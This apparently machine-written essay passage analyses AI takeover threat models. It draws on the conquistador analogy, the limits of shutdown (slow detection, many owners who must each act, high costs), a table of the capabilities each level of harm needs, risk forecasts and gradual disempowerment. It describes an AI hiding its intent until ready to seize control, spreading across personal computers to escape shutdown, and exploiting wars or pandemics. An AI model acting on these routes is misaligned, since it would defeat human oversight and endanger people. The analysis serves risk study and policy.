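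According to Kokotajlo's essay, Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Spanish made up about 1% of the attacking force. The defenders had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. After winning, the Spanish broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers.

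Cortés's allies had their own reasons to fight. The leaders of Tlaxcala, the city that sheltered him, were already thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs. They needed to believe only that Cortés would help them against a nearer enemy, and did not have to want Spanish rule. A government at war might accept an AI's help for a similar reason, even if it would never knowingly choose to be ruled by one. Depending on native labour for generations after the conquest did not stop the Spanish from ruling.

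Many historians give disease more credit than Kokotajlo did. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond describes how an epidemic killed the emperor and most of his court around 1526, and then his chosen heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Europeans took much longer to conquer most of Africa, where local diseases killed the invaders.

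Kokotajlo answered a critic who raised this point by supposing that disease had cut the defenders' strength by 90%. A conqueror who seemed able to defeat a society 10,000 times his size could then really defeat one only 1,000 times his size, which would still be remarkable. The critic replied that a society that loses 90% of its people may lose nearly all its ability to organise, because its chain of command collapses. The critic's account seems to fit the fall of the Incas better. It also suggests that a takeover would be much easier for an AI during a war or a pandemic, whether or not the AI had caused the crisis.

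Kokotajlo's third case doesn't depend on an epidemic. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, captured several ports around the Indian Ocean despite being heavily outnumbered. But holding ports with the help of a navy is much easier than ruling a continent. Kokotajlo later read more history and wrote in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

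All three men succeeded, but a fair estimate of a small force's chances would also have to include failed expeditions. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four eventually reached Mexico. The soldiers in the successful conquests could also eat local food and repair their own equipment. An AI that lost contact with its suppliers would be in a worse position than Cortés when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, because he could still walk to his allies in Tlaxcala.

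### When an off switch is a veto

People could stop any current AI by cutting the power to its servers. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that claims about the difficulty of shutting down a malfunctioning AI need substantial further assumptions and evidence to support fears of an existential catastrophe. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward while an AI stays in known buildings, but says it is unclear whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread across personal computers. Most personal computers could not run today's leading models, but smaller or more efficient models might escape shutdown this way.

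People can stop an AI by cutting its power only if they notice the danger in time, agree to act and accept the disruption that follows.

OpenAI took ten days to notice the attack on Hugging Face, although its agents made little effort to hide. An AI that behaved well until it was ready to seize control would give people far fewer warning signs.

Agreement becomes harder as the number of people who must act grows. Suppose that copies of a dangerous AI run in data centres with *n* different owners, and that each owner has an independent chance *q* of shutting down in time. The chance that every copy stops is

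$$q^{\,n}.$$

If ten owners each have a 90% chance of shutting down their site and decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is only 35%. A single grid operator who could disconnect all ten sites, and was just as likely to act as each owner, would raise this to 90%, but could also shut them down by mistake or under pressure from a rival. The owners' decisions would not be fully independent, since a frightening attack might persuade them all to act and a clever excuse might reassure them all.

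*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players had to decide what the attack meant for national security before recommending a response to the president. A real government would also have to persuade other countries that it wasn't using the attack as an excuse to shut down their computers.

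The damage a shutdown would cause depends on how far the AI has spread. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against an AI distributed around the world. Governments could use a high-altitude nuclear explosion to disable electronics, shut down the internet, or send specialised AI to fight the rogue one. None is reliable, according to *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025). An explosion could provoke nuclear retaliation, and the internet has no central switch. A government might reasonably hesitate to use such measures even against a real threat.

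A simple calculation shows why it might wait too long. If a shutdown would cost *C*, and failing to stop a dangerous AI would cost *L*, a shutdown is worthwhile when the probability of danger *p* satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Switching off one suspicious test run disrupts so little that a faint suspicion is enough to justify it. But once hospitals, food deliveries and armies run on the same AI, *C* may be so large that leaders demand near certainty before shutting it down. If *L* is human extinction, even a small probability could justify a very disruptive shutdown, but leaders who doubt that extinction is possible won't weigh the decision that way.

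People can lower *C* in advance. A grid company could practise running for a day without AI, and a hospital could keep a separate system for ordering medicine. The practice runs would also show whether staff still knew how to do the work. A country that had never tried to run its grid without AI would not know whether it could manage after switching the AI off.

### What each level of harm takes

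*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never regain real influence over their future. Each level of harm requires different abilities:

| Harm | What an AI would need | Physical limits that still protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Damage on the scale of a war or pandemic | Access to dangerous equipment, or a few human helpers | Scarce materials, slow and difficult practical work |
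| Irreversible collapse | Severe damage in most regions, and some reason why survivors could never rebuild | Distance, local food, scattered tools and knowledge |
| Takeover by force | A threat that people cannot remove | The AI's need for electricity, repairs and human enforcers |
| Disempowerment by consent | People who keep handing it decisions until they can't take them back | Almost none |
| Extinction in a single campaign | All four of RAND's requirements at once | Isolated communities, and the AI's need for maintainers |
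| Extinction after a takeover | Lasting control, then machines that replace people | The time it takes to build those machines |

The AI's dependence on people offers little protection against large but limited damage, because the harm would be done before its power supply failed. Practical obstacles matter more, such as the laboratory skills that most beginners failed to acquire from a chatbot. Chaos would make ruling for decades harder, but it would hardly hinder a single act of destruction.

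Forecasters also give these outcomes very different probabilities. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes an older study in which a group that included 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. Those figures imply about a one-in-six chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, more than 25 times the group's estimate for the rest of the century.

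*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a newer project in which AI forecasters predict harms of many sizes, from a thousand deaths to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People can check forecasts of smaller disasters afterwards, unlike forecasts of extinction. But forecasters who predict small disasters well might still predict extinction badly, because an AI could cause many small disasters without fully meeting any of RAND's last three requirements.

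People could also lose power by consenting to it, which would not require an AI to defeat them. Boudreaux, a researcher at RAND, worries in its *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) about harms that slowly weaken people's institutions and their ability to shape their own lives, which he thinks could happen without general AI. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on large-scale AI risks, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people hand over more power as AI automates more of the economy.

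Delegating work to AI does not by itself disempower people, since a company that lets AI manage its warehouses can still go back to human managers. It would lose that option if the managers retired, nobody trained replacements and its customers came to expect prices it could offer only by using AI. Physical limits would not prevent this, because people would keep supplying the AI with electricity and spare parts as long as the arrangement seemed to benefit them.
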